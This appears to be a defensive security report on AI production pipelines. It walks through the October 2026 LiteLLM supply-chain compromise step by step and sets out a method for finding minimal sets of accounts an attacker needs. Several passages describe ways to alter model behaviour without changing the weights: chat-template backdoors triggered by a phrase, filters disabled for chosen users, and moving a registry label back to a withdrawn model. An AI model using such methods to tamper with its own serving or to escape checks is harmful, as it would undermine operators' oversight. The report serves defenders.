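# Attack surface of AI production pipelines beyond the model file

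## The parts of an AI release pipeline and what each vouches for

An AI model reaches its users through a release pipeline, the systems that take the model and its serving software from source to production and roll them back when a release fails. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. The rest of the pipeline is ordinary software that builds the serving code, signs it, stores it, decides whether it may run, monitors it and replaces it. An attacker who controls one of these systems can change what users receive without altering the weights.

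Each part of the pipeline supplies a claim that the other parts and their operators rely on without rechecking. An attack usually either makes one of these claims false or exploits something that a true claim does not cover.

This report does not cover attacks on the model's own contents: poisoned training data, tampered weights, and model file formats that can run hidden code when opened. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, covers poisoning and weight tampering as well as the surrounding systems.

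### One release, from commit to production

Suppose a company runs its customer assistant on a 140 GB language model, which has roughly 70 billion weights at two bytes each. The company serves the model on Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines (a cluster) and keeps the number of copies running that the operators have set. An engineer has changed the serving software and wants to release it with a new version of the model.

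The engineer starts by logging in through the identity provider, the service that verifies the identity of people and programs. It issues tokens, which are strings that give whoever holds them the access of the account they belong to. (Here "token" always means this credential, not the fragments of text that a language model reads.) The source repository, the build machines and the cluster all rely on the identity provider to establish which engineer or program sent a request, because they have no other way to tell. Every later step relies on it too, because programs also log in.

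Her change is a commit, a recorded set of edits to the source code. The policy configuration, a file of machine-read rules, determines what may be merged, released, admitted or served. At this company, the rules require a second engineer to approve a change before it can be merged into the main version. After the merge, everyone downstream assumes that the rules allowed it, but somebody has permission to edit the rules file.

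The build platform then turns the commit into a container image, a packaged file system that holds the serving software and its dependencies and starts as a unit. The image is an artifact, meaning any file or bundle that the pipeline produces or moves. Others trust the build platform to have made the image from that commit. The platform can record this in an attestation, which is a signed statement about an artifact. Some attestations record other facts, such as a test the artifact passed. An attestation of which source, build platform and instructions produced an artifact is called its provenance.

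How far provenance can be trusted depends on who could have written it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, grades builds on this basis. At the lowest level, provenance exists but is easy to forge. At the highest current level, the build platform generates the provenance itself and prevents the build steps from accessing the signing secret. Even then, truthful provenance can describe a malicious image, because SLSA does not assess the quality of the code or the honesty of its producer. An artifact's level also does not depend on the levels of its dependencies.

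The release then goes through testing. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, describes the usual check before production as a mix of automated performance evaluations and manual review. If the release passes, the company's release system signs it. The signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved those exact bytes, so the signing key vouches for who approved the release.

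The signed image goes to a container registry. The weights, which are awkward to pack into an image at this size, go to a model registry, and the serving machines fetch them from there at startup. A model registry maps model names, versions and stages (such as "testing" or "production") to files. Each entry is a claim that a certain name refers to certain bytes. SLSA defines a registry as whoever can change which artifacts consumers accept under a name. If consumers accept only packages signed with a particular key, then access to that key is, in effect, the registry. A search of a real pipeline for servers labeled as registries will therefore probably miss one.

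To deploy, the engineer submits a description of the workload to the cluster, specifying the image, the number of copies and the settings. Before the cluster starts anything, the admission check compares this description with the policy, which may require, for instance, a signature from the release key. The check covers only the description, not what the program downloads or does afterwards. Someone must also decide in advance whether the cluster blocks the workload (fail closed) or lets it through (fail open) when the check cannot finish, for example because the signature service is down.

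Once the release is live, a telemetry bus carries its telemetry (logs, metrics and traces) to the people and programs that use it. They trust it to show how the release behaves, and may widen or halt the rollout based on it.

As a release moves through the pipeline, the evidence store collects records of what happened: attestations, test results, approvals and audit logs. These records justify the release or help to reconstruct an incident. Some organisations also write signatures or attestations to a transparency log, an append-only public or shared log whose past entries nobody can change without detection.

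If the release misbehaves, the company returns to its rollback target, which is an earlier version together with the pointer to it. Calling it the rollback target implies that this version is safe to return to, and people are usually in a hurry when they rely on that.

### Tags, digests and signatures

A digest is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from an artifact's bytes. Changing even one byte changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same digest. A tag is a readable name, such as "latest", that points to an artifact, and the tag's owner can usually point it to a different one. IBM's *Digests versus image tags* gives a harmless example in which the tag "redis:3", for an image of the Redis database, pointed to version 3.2.10 and later to 3.2.11.

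A cluster that deploys an image by tag instead of digest can end up running two programs under one name, even if nobody edits the deployment. Suppose the company deploys its server under the tag "chat-server:stable" on Monday, and on Tuesday somebody moves the tag to a different image. The Kubernetes documentation page *Images* explains that, by default, a machine downloads an image with this sort of tag only if it doesn't already have a copy. A machine that ran the server on Monday will therefore restart Monday's program, while one that joins the cluster on Wednesday will download Tuesday's. If the deployment had specified the digest, both machines would run the same bytes even after the tag moved. When a deployment specifies both a tag and a digest, Kubernetes uses only the digest to fetch the image. Some clusters add an admission controller, a program that takes part in the admission check,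 to replace tags with digests as workloads arrive.

A digest identifies which bytes are running, but the cluster needs the signature to check whether anyone approved them. To verify a signature, a program computes the digest of the file it received and uses the signer's public key to test whether the signature matches. A match means that the key was used to sign exactly these bytes. The test still succeeds if the bytes were already malicious when they reached the signing step.

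This happened to LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that passes applications' requests on to many different AI model providers. LiteLLM (2026) disclosed that on 21 October 2026 its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. That version would have passed a check that it came from LiteLLM's pipeline, even though it contained malware that steals credentials.

### Intact weights, changed behaviour

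A model's answers depend not only on its weights but also on the server software, the text placed around the user's question, the filters and the choice of version. The best-documented cases of these other parts affecting answers are accidents.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes several weeks of degraded answers from its Claude models to infrastructure bugs alone. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change to load balancing. A misconfiguration on another set of servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A compiler fault sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the degradation users reported, partly because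 the model often recovered well from isolated mistakes.

A single sentence of configuration can contribute to a drop in output quality. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic tried to make Claude Code, its programming tool, less wordy by adding an instruction to its system prompt, the standing text that an operator places ahead of the user's request. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt coding quality, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. It was one of three changes behind six weeks of complaints. None of the three affected the model's weights, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

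In both episodes, people authorized to change the settings made a mistake. An attacker with the same access could target a change at one customer or one kind of question.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of targeting on the chat template, a small program that runs on every request and arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, they report that after they altered only the template, a trigger phrase cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable loss on ordinary questions. In GGUF, a common single-file format, the template is stored with the weights, so altering it changes the file's digest, but users can detect the change only if they have a trustworthy digest of the original to compare. If the template is a separate file, a digest of the weights does not cover it.

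Tampering with policy can do similar damage from outside the model. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an attacker who controls the filters on a model's inputs and outputs could switch them off for chosen users or queries while the system still looked normal to security monitoring.

Attacking the version pointer takes even less effort. Suppose the company withdrew last month's model because it revealed customers' account details. That model still has the right digest and a valid signature, so someone who can move the registry's "production" label back to it can return it to use without forging anything.

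### Where an attacker starts

The same component can be easy or hard to attack depending on what the attacker already holds.

An outsider with a stolen token has all the access of the token's account. The identity provider wrongly identifies the outsider as the account's legitimate user, and every other system relies on that identification. SLSA cites the Codecov attack, in which an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage location from which users downloaded directly. Tokens can also leak through routine logging. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a bug that could copy request headers, including readable API keys, into spending logs and traces, where anyone with access to the telemetry system could find them.

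A compromised supplier can introduce malicious code through a dependency or tool that the pipeline already runs. The pipeline's internal claims may all still be true, including that the right engineer merged the right commit and that the right builder built it. An earlier attack on LiteLLM, also in March 2026, began this way. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how attackers moved existing tags of a component of Trivy, a security scanner, to a malicious release. LiteLLM's build ran Trivy without pinning a version, and the malicious code stole the token LiteLLM used to publish its packages.

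From then on the attackers held a stolen token, so an investigator can infer little about where an attack will end from the attackers' starting position. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says two malicious packages were live for about 40 minutes. Customers who ran the official container image were not affected because it used pinned dependencies. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the attacker also used a compromised GitHub account to close the public security disclosure and make 70 private source repositories public.

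An identity provider can correctly verify that an insider's account is genuine, but this does little to stop the insider from misusing it. SLSA mentions a contractor at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, who used his repository access to push a change that redirected funds to himself. A second reviewer could have caught the change. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models.

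An attacker on the network or in storage swaps files after the company has approved them, either in transit between the registry and the user or on disk. Digests and signatures work best against this kind of attack, because the swapped bytes no longer match them. But someone has to check them when the file is used, and that takes time. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, can take up to 26 seconds. The example model has more than forty times as many weights, and an operator under pressure to restart servers quickly may check only once, at upload, in which case a file altered on disk afterward would load without an error.

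The table lists the claims from the walk through the pipeline. "Who relies on it" means whoever acts on the claim without checking it independently.

| Component | Claim that others accept | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Build platform and its container image | This image came from that commit, through these build steps | The release system that signs it; the admission check |
| Signing key | The holder of this key approved exactly these bytes | The admission check; customers who download the release |
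| Identity provider | This request comes from this person or program | Every other system in the pipeline |
| Policy configuration | The rules allow this action | Source repository, release system, admission check, serving software |
| Model registry | This name and version mean these bytes | Serving machines at startup; engineers who choose a version |
| Telemetry | The release behaves like this in production | On-call engineers; software that widens or halts a rollout |
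| Evidence store | These builds, tests and approvals took place | Auditors; incident investigators; whoever approves the release |
| Rollback target | This earlier version is safe to return to | On-call engineers; automatic rollback |

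## The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026, step by step

The attack on LiteLLM in October 2026 involved most of the components in the table above. The attacker started with one leaked key and gained control of the company's release pipeline, which then published malware as version 1.107.0.

LiteLLM is a valuable target because the machines that run the gateway tend to hold API keys for several model providers, and often cloud credentials and database passwords. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) cites an estimate by the software security firm Socket that LiteLLM is downloaded about 23 million times a week.

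Jensen and Wang (2026), LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers, give the fullest account of the attack in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. LiteLLM calls this account, published on 23 October, canonical. It supersedes the company's first updates, which said that the attacker had taken GitHub tokens from the logs of an internal server. That explanation still appears in some early news reports. Outsiders could examine the malicious packages, but readers largely have to rely on the company's account of what happened inside its systems before the release.

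The timeline gives each step and the component that failed. All times are in UTC.

| Time | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM commits a master key to a public repository and never revokes it | Identity provider: a leaked credential stayed valid |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to take an organisation owner's GitHub token | Identity provider: an experimental tool held a token with an owner's full rights |
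| 10 October, 22:11–22:12 | The attacker's build jobs collect two maintainers' tokens | Build platform: unreviewed code could read secrets |
| Early in the week of 19 October | LiteLLM relaxes its release approval | Policy configuration: two ordinary accounts now sufficed |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and points the release process at a lookalike repository | Policy configuration: an owner's token could switch the rules off |
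| 21 October, before 11:39 | One stolen identity triggers the release and another approves it | Identity provider: one attacker passed for two engineers |
| 21 October, before publication | The pipeline builds and signs the malicious version | Build platform and signing key: both processed the wrong source |
| 21 October, 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI | Package registry: it accepted an upload from the genuine pipeline |
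| 21 October, 11:46 | Container tags start pointing to the malicious image | Container registries: familiar names now meant malicious bytes |
| 21 October, 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release runs | Evidence store: a stolen account could erase records |
| 21 October, 13:23 | PyPI blocks the malicious version | |
| 21 October, 14:20 | The last malicious container tags are gone | |

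### A leaked key that still worked

On 27 May 2026, LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose changes to code. The company quickly spotted the mistake, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys it needed to revoke, but it did not revoke the master key.

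Overwriting a commit removes it from the repository's visible history, but anyone who has already copied the key can still use it. The attacker used this key on 10 October, 136 days after it leaked.

The platform held a GitHub token because its agents needed one to open pull requests (proposed changes that others can review and merge). The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full rights. LiteLLM could instead have created a service account, which belongs to a program, and limited it to the repositories the agents worked on. By extracting the token, the attacker gained owner-level access to all the company's repositories.

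Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password, gave no protection because the token came from GitHub's command-line program, and GitHub issues such tokens after the user has passed the two-factor check. GitHub also asks owners to confirm their identity again before some sensitive actions, but Jensen and Wang point out that this does not apply to command-line tokens.

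### From one identity to three

The attacker then used the build platform to steal more tokens. GitHub can run scripted jobs, called workflows, on the code in a repository, and LiteLLM gave these jobs access to various secrets. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) dates the theft to 22:11–22:12 UTC on 10 October. The attacker committed new jobs to throwaway branches, which are side versions of the code that need no approval until someone wants to merge them. The jobs sent the secrets to a web address the attacker controlled, and minutes later the attacker deleted both runs.

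This gave the attacker the command-line tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, and tokens for several other internal systems. The attacker then searched those systems for more credentials, mainly keys for paid access to AI models.

The attacker already had an owner's token that could change any repository, but also used two less powerful accounts. Jensen and Wang think this was to avoid notice. When one engineer proposes a change and another approves it, the log looks routine, whereas an owner overriding the rules stands out.

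The next dated step towards the release came eleven days later. If LiteLLM had noticed the odd build jobs in that time and revoked the owner's and maintainers' tokens, the attacker would have lost the identities used on 21 October.

### The approval tied to one device

LiteLLM had already strengthened its release process after attackers published malicious versions of its package in March 2026. According to *LiteLLM*, a report in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, the company moved releases to a private repository, signed its container images and made its container tags immutable. It also adopted trusted publishing for its releases on PyPI (the Python Package Index, the main public source of Python packages). With trusted publishing, PyPI accepts uploads from a designated release workflow, so a project doesn't need a long-lived upload token that someone could steal.

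These measures give little protection once the attacker controls the workflow. PyPI accepts whatever the designated workflow uploads, and the pipeline signs whatever it builds. Immutable tags keep an attacker from replacing version 1.106.2, but this attacker published a new version. Tags such as "latest" can't be immutable because they have to move with each release.

The strongest protection was the approval step. Normally, an authorized engineer started a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. Under this rule, a remote attacker with engineers' stolen tokens could start a release but not approve it.

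Early in the week of the attack, LiteLLM temporarily relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release between them. It wanted to release more often and to deliver backports, which are bug fixes copied into older versions that customers still run. The relaxed rule was in force on 21 October, when the attacker held three engineers' tokens.

Jensen and Wang say the attacker could have relaxed or removed the device rule with the owner's token anyway. The events of that morning support this, although the company had just loosened the rule and so had an interest in saying it. The attacker used the owner's token to disable other restrictions, and the release still went through. Removing the device rule as well would have left another conspicuous entry in the audit log, which might have helped if someone had been watching the log. But it was between three and five in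 the morning in California, and the company's staff did not learn until later that a release was under way.

The owner's token made the attack possible, and the relaxation made it easier and less noticeable. Even if a rule requires a particular laptop, an attacker can get around it by taking over an account that can edit the rule.

### A genuine release from the wrong source

On 21 October the attacker set out to change where the release process got its code. LiteLLM kept the instructions for this process in a repository with tightly restricted approvals. The attacker first tried to have the change merged there in the normal way, but the approval requirement, the only control that held during the attack, blocked it.

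The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and push the change directly. The Hacker News places this between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC. From then on, the release process took its source from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike whose name adds a hyphen to that of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm".

The attacker triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The release system recorded these as actions by two authorized engineers and let the release proceed. This two-person rule only requires two accounts, so it fails when one person controls both.

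The pipeline's signature was therefore genuine, so verifying it would not have exposed the malware. Reading the public source code would not have exposed it either. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* reports that GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese firm, compared the PyPI package with the source code that LiteLLM's GitHub repository listed for version 1.107.0 and found three malicious files that were only in the package.

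The attack was visible in the container image's build records, which named the lookalike repository as the source, according to Help Net Security. A person reading them might easily have missed the hyphen in the lookalike's name, but a customer's admission check that required the exact name "BerriAI/litellm" could have rejected the image automatically.

The malicious version reached PyPI at 11:39, in seven builds that covered Windows, macOS and Linux. The container images followed at 11:46 on Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry. The tags "v1.107.0", "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" now pointed to malicious images. A company that deployed using one of the last three tags could receive the malware without choosing to upgrade.

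At 11:53 and 11:54 the attacker deleted the records of the staging and production runs. Help Net Security, drawing on LiteLLM's early updates, reports that the attacker used a third engineer's account and that the deletions left investigators with fewer logs. The build records that named the lookalike repository survived.

### What the malicious version did

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents an analysis of the malware by security teams at Microsoft. The malware's main technique was to use files that Python processes automatically at startup, so it ran whenever anyone started Python in the affected environment, even for a program that had nothing to do with LiteLLM.

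This complicated the clean-up because, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, starting Python or its package installer, pip, to check for the malicious version would set the malware off again. LiteLLM told users to delete the files from the command line before running pip and, if possible, to rebuild the whole environment from version 1.106.2.

The malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, browser passwords and the login files of AI coding tools. It also queried LiteLLM's database for the keys to model providers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. A separate program checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of a server, then downloaded code from that server and ran it. By changing the file or the code, the attacker could give infected machines new tasks long after the malicious version was gone from PyPI.

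*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Wiz took the figure from ClickPy, a service that publishes PyPI download statistics, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. Downloads do not translate directly into victims, because automated builds may download the same package many times and security scanners download packages to inspect them. The figure also leaves out anyone who pulled the malicious container images from Docker Hub or GitHub.

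Socket estimates that LiteLLM is downloaded 23 million times a week, which works out to roughly 240,000 downloads of all versions in the 104 minutes that 1.107.0 was available, about five times Wiz's figure. The two companies may count differently, but the gap suggests that many users installed older versions during that time, perhaps because they had pinned them.

### Detection and containment

Several security companies detected the attack within six minutes of the malicious release being published, according to TecnoAndroid. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reported it at 12:06. LiteLLM did not learn of it until shortly before 13:00.

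PyPI had blocked the version by 13:23, but the container images took longer to remove. The malicious tags on GitHub's registry stopped working at 13:51, while those on Docker Hub remained until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people with access to its account there, at six in the morning. By then, Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), first published at 13:41, had been warning the public for more than half an hour. Restricting who can publish to a registry is sensible, but here it also delayed the removal of malicious images.

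LiteLLM locked its public registries so that nobody could publish more images. Once it suspected that the attacker held GitHub accounts, it removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident was unaffected, which it temporarily made an owner. It didn't limit the removals to the three engineers whose tokens it knew about because, at that stage, it couldn't be sure there were no others.

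The company also began treating every token, key and login it owned as stolen. It believes it has traced all the tokens the attacker could have reached, but decided to revoke the rest too, across its internal systems and its suppliers' platforms. On 23 October it replaced the key that signs its container images, according to LiteLLM's incident post. Customers who used the company's private enterprise registry were not affected.

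To contain the attack, LiteLLM advised everyone who had installed 1.107.0 to change every password and key that the affected computer could reach. They had little time, because within about four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was already testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could open. Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on a victim's cloud account at the victim's expense. When Martin reported on the attack on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the malicious release.

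## How to list the targets and rank them

A useful inventory shows how few components an attacker needs to control, as well as which safeguards exist. In the October attack, the attacker needed only one stolen token belonging to an owner to switch off LiteLLM's release rules and redirect its build. The company had a signing key, an approval rule and a restricted repository, so a list of these safeguards alone would have looked reassuring.

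A sufficient set is a group of components or accounts that together give an attacker everything needed to reach a goal. The goal may be to put a malicious artifact into production, to hide it there, or to prevent its removal. The sets worth finding are the smallest ones, in which the attacker needs every member. (Reliability engineers call the equivalent groups of failures "minimal cut sets".)

### Listing the components

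To find its own sufficient sets, the company with the 140 GB customer assistant can start by following one recent release from commit to production and listing every program, machine and account involved. It should then compare the list with the accounts in its identity provider, the secrets its build jobs can read, and its suppliers' invoices. The comparison will probably reveal components that nobody thinks of as part of a release.

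Scanners, build runners, monitoring vendors and backups are easy to forget. A security scanner runs inside the build, where it may be able to read secrets; the March attack on LiteLLM began with a scanner. A build runner, the machine that carries out build jobs, can alter whatever it builds. A monitoring vendor may install its own software on the serving machines, and the company may use the vendor's measurements to decide whether to continue a rollout. Backups often contain old passwords and keys, and they determine what the company can recover after a disaster.

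Internal tools belong on the list too. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes the ShadowRay campaign, in which attackers compromised more than five thousand servers through Ray, software that spreads computing jobs across many machines. The interface for submitting jobs did not require a login.

The company also has to list the services it buys. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), the provider of a fully managed AI service runs most of the infrastructure, and customers may see little of it. Providers may also change how they serve a model without telling anyone. The company can still record the provider's staff and systems as having write access, and ask for a list of the provider's components and independent audit results. It also needs to list its own logins to the service, because IBM researchers cited in *Towards Secure MLOps*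 found that attackers with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models on several widely used machine-learning platforms.

### Recording who controls each component

For each component, the company records who and what can write to it, who can change its access rules, and which decisions depend on it. Part of its inventory might look like this:

| Component | Who and what can write to it | Who can change its access rules | Decisions that depend on it |
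|---|---|---|---|
| Policy configuration | Engineers, after one approval; the owner account directly | Repository owners | What may merge, ship and start |
| Build runner | Every build job, including its scanners and dependencies | Build platform administrators | What the release system signs |
| Container registry | The release system; the owner account | Registry administrators | Which image a name refers to |
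| Model registry | Training jobs; a dozen machine-learning engineers | The platform team | Which weights the servers load |
| Monitoring service | Serving machines; the vendor's staff | One company administrator; the vendor's staff | Whether a rollout widens or stops |
| Backups | The backup program | Storage administrators | What a recovery restores |

The column on access rules matters because people who can't write to a component may be able to give themselves permission. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, gives the example of a repository administrator who removes a branch's protection, pushes a change and then restores the protection. The settings look correct before and afterwards, so only an audit log will show that the protection was removed.

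The list of targets should be based on the permissions the systems actually grant, because an architecture diagram shows only the intended access. SLSA describes access configurations as "almost impossible to get right and keep right", partly because accounts tend to receive more rights than they need.

Some entries will remain blank. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) give a safeguard the lowest score if they can't find evidence of it. The company can be equally cautious and assume that an attacker could write to any component whose writers it can't identify.

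### Drawing the dependencies

The next step is to turn the table into a diagram, with an arrow from one component to another wherever control of the first gives some control of the second. SLSA represents a supply chain as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows never form a loop. This suits artifacts, because a package can't be one of its own inputs.

Control can be circular, however. A company might keep its identity provider's settings in a repository that users log in to through the same identity provider. An attacker who takes over the repository can change those settings, and one who takes over the identity provider can log in to the repository. When each component in a loop gives full control of the next, an attacker who takes over any one of them can take over the rest.

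The diagram also has to distinguish checks that an attacker must defeat together from alternative routes. If the cluster requires both a signature and an approval, the attacker needs to get past both. If it accepts images from any of three build platforms, compromising one is enough.

Software can generate the diagram for a pipeline too large to draw by hand. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Bitton and colleagues that used one such program, MulVAL, but object that the method also relies on weights chosen by experts, so two organisations could get different results.

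### Finding the smallest sets: a worked example

Suppose the company's cluster accepts a container image only if all of these conditions hold:

- The image carries a valid signature.
- It passes the policy.
- It is the image that the name in the container registry resolves to.

The owner account can edit the policy, trigger signing and push images to the registry. An attacker with its token can therefore meet every condition without compromising any other target.

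The company might now give each right to a different account and expect an attacker to need all three. In fact, two are enough. The attacker always needs the push account, because otherwise the name keeps pointing to the genuine image. But there are two ways past the signature check: use the signing account to sign the malicious image, or use the policy account to drop the signature requirement. The rest of the policy is no obstacle to a malicious image whose description follows the rules. The attacker therefore needs:

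(signing OR policy) AND push

The smallest sets are signing with push, and policy with push. Both have two members. The same formula shows which ways of dividing the rights help:

| How the company divides the rights | Smallest sufficient set | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One account holds all three | That account | 1 |
| Account A edits policy and pushes; B triggers signing | A | 1 |
| Account A triggers signing and pushes; B edits policy | A | 1 |
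| Account A edits policy and triggers signing; B pushes | A and B | 2 |
| Three accounts hold one right each | The push account and either of the others | 2 |

Using two accounts helps only if the company separates the right to push from the other two rights. A third account does not raise the minimum further.

The formula assumes that the policy can only accept or refuse an image. Some clusters also let the policy rewrite workloads as they arrive, for example to replace tags with digests. Anyone who can edit such a policy could drop the signature requirement and substitute an image from another registry, which would bring the minimum back to one.

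It also leaves out attacks that happen before signing. If a compromised build runner inserts malicious code into the next genuine release, the release system will sign and push it as usual. The runner is therefore a sufficient set on its own.

The model's weights need a separate calculation because they don't pass through the admission check. If nothing else checks the version labelled "production" in the model registry, the right to move that label is a sufficient set by itself.

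The other two goals can have very different minimums. To hide a malicious image, an attacker must deal with every record that would expose it, such as the source host's audit log, the cluster's log and the telemetry. This may take several accounts, unless all the records end up in one system whose administrator can delete them. The attacker also can't control some observers. In October, outside security companies spotted the malware first.

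Preventing removal is often easier. To restore the previous version, the on-call engineers need a working login, an intact copy of that version and a policy that still allows restoring it. An attacker only has to break one of these. The company can increase the number of things an attacker has to break by providing alternatives, such as a second copy or an emergency login that does not use the normal identity provider.

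### When two accounts count as one

Using separate accounts for signing and pushing only helps if an attacker can't get both in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that each account has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the two events are independent, the chance that both happen in the same year is 2% × 2% = 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

Now suppose both accounts log in through one identity provider, which has a 2% chance of being compromised each year. An attacker who takes it over can log in as either account, so the chance of losing both is back to about 2%, and separating the accounts has barely reduced the risk. Even if the identity provider had only a 0.04% chance of compromise, it would double the original risk of losing both.

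The 0.04% figure is optimistic even without a shared identity provider, because attackers use the first account to look for the second. The LiteLLM attacker used the owner's token to steal two engineers' tokens the same day.

Companies often make this mistake with approvals, as LiteLLM did when it relaxed its release rule. SLSA lists one person controlling several accounts as a threat and says automated accounts are a common way this happens. An engineer who controls a program with review rights can propose a change from one account and approve it from the other. The remedy is to track everyone with review rights who can also control such a program, and either bar automated accounts from contributing and reviewing or require more human reviewers.

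Two different people may not provide two independent checks. SLSA does not currently address reviewers who collude or who approve changes without reading them. An inventory can show that a second person's approval was required, but not whether that person looked at the code.

Teams may share a build platform deliberately. SLSA recommends trusting as few platforms as possible, because each one adds attack surface and takes skilled manual work to secure. Whether this conflicts with the advice to split rights depends on how the company uses the extra platform. If every image has to pass an independent check there, an attacker must defeat that check too. If each team runs its own build platform and production accepts images from all of them, the attacker can choose the weakest. In that case, a single well-defended platform is usually better, even though compromising it is still enough for an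 attack to succeed.

### Ranking the sets

The company can rank its sets first by size, then by how easily an attacker could get in, and then by how long the attack would probably go unnoticed. To judge ease of entry, it should consider how many people and programs have access, how long their tokens last, and whether outside code runs on the component. To estimate detection time, it should identify who would notice the attack, which record would alert them, and whether the attacker could alter that record.

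Here is a possible ranking for the example company before it splits the owner account's rights:

| Rank | Sufficient set | Size | Ease of entry | Likely time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build runner | 1 | Easy: every scanner and dependency runs code there | Weeks: the image has a genuine signature |
| 2 | Right to move the model registry's "production" label | 1 | Moderate: a dozen engineers have it | Days: answers change without a new software release |
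| 3 | Owner account | 1 | Moderate: one token, stored on a laptop | Hours, if someone reads the audit log |
| 4 | Identity provider administrator | 1 | Hard: two people, both with hardware keys | Days: the logins look normal |
| 5 | An engineer's signing account and another's push account | 2 | Moderate: two tokens on separate machines | Days: both actions look routine |

Ranking sets by size first can be misleading. Suppose the identity provider's administrator account has a 0.1% chance of compromise each year, while the two engineers' tokens have a 10% chance each. If the compromises are independent, the chance of losing both tokens is 1%, ten times the risk to the administrator account. The company should move a set up or down the ranking when the difference in ease of entry is this large.

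The ranking also doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do. Huang and colleagues score an attack's feasibility separately from its impact, and the system's owner supplies or confirms the impact score. Separate scores make it easier to see whether people disagree about how an attack would work or about how much it would matter.

The company has to list and rank the targets again after each fix. As long as the owner account can do everything, an attacker has little reason to steal two engineers' tokens. Once the company splits the owner's rights, those tokens become more important.

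### What the published threat lists cover

Several published lists can help the company check its inventory. SLSA's threat map covers nine stages, from a dishonest producer to the use of the finished package, and gives a known attack for each. Its example for the build stage is the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which attackers altered the build platform to add malicious code to each build. The map is a good starting point for everything up to publication. It also includes usage, but SLSA doesn't address the threats at that stage.

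The Coalition for Secure AI sorts its threats into data, models, applications and infrastructure. Its list is more useful than SLSA for purchased services and AI-specific parts. One entry covers evaluations that nobody can reproduce, which would let someone get a malicious model approved with fraudulent results. In its tables, the coalition repeatedly recommends signatures but never lists the theft of a signing key.

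MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them. ATLAS describes what attackers do, so the company would have to identify which of its components each technique affects. The Coalition for Secure AI finds that ATLAS and similar frameworks focus on deployed models and don't adequately cover weaknesses introduced during development. *Towards Secure MLOps*, which uses ATLAS to organise its survey, partly supports this. Only eight of the 29 attack techniques in its main table also belong to traditional IT security, including the use of stolen accounts and supply chain compromise. Most of the others target data, models or their inputs and outputs.

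The survey's own account of attack surfaces is closer to a component list. It includes identity providers, policies, base images (images that other images build on) and registries, and notes that attackers may manipulate monitoring and logging systems to hide or exaggerate an incident.

The table compares the lists with the eight components of the example pipeline. The ATLAS row covers the techniques and remedies that the survey tabulates.

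| List | Treats as targets | Treats mainly as safeguards | Has no entry for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA threat map and threat descriptions | Container image, signing key, user accounts, policy configuration, package registries, build and change records | None | Telemetry and rollback target, which have no stage on the map |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Container image (through its dependencies), identity provider, content filters, stored models, evaluation records | Signing key, telemetry | Rollback target |
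| ATLAS | User accounts, software and models from suppliers | Signing, content filters, telemetry, records of a model's history | Rollback target |
| *Towards Secure MLOps* | Base images, identity provider, policy configuration, registries, telemetry | Signing key, audit records, rollback | None |
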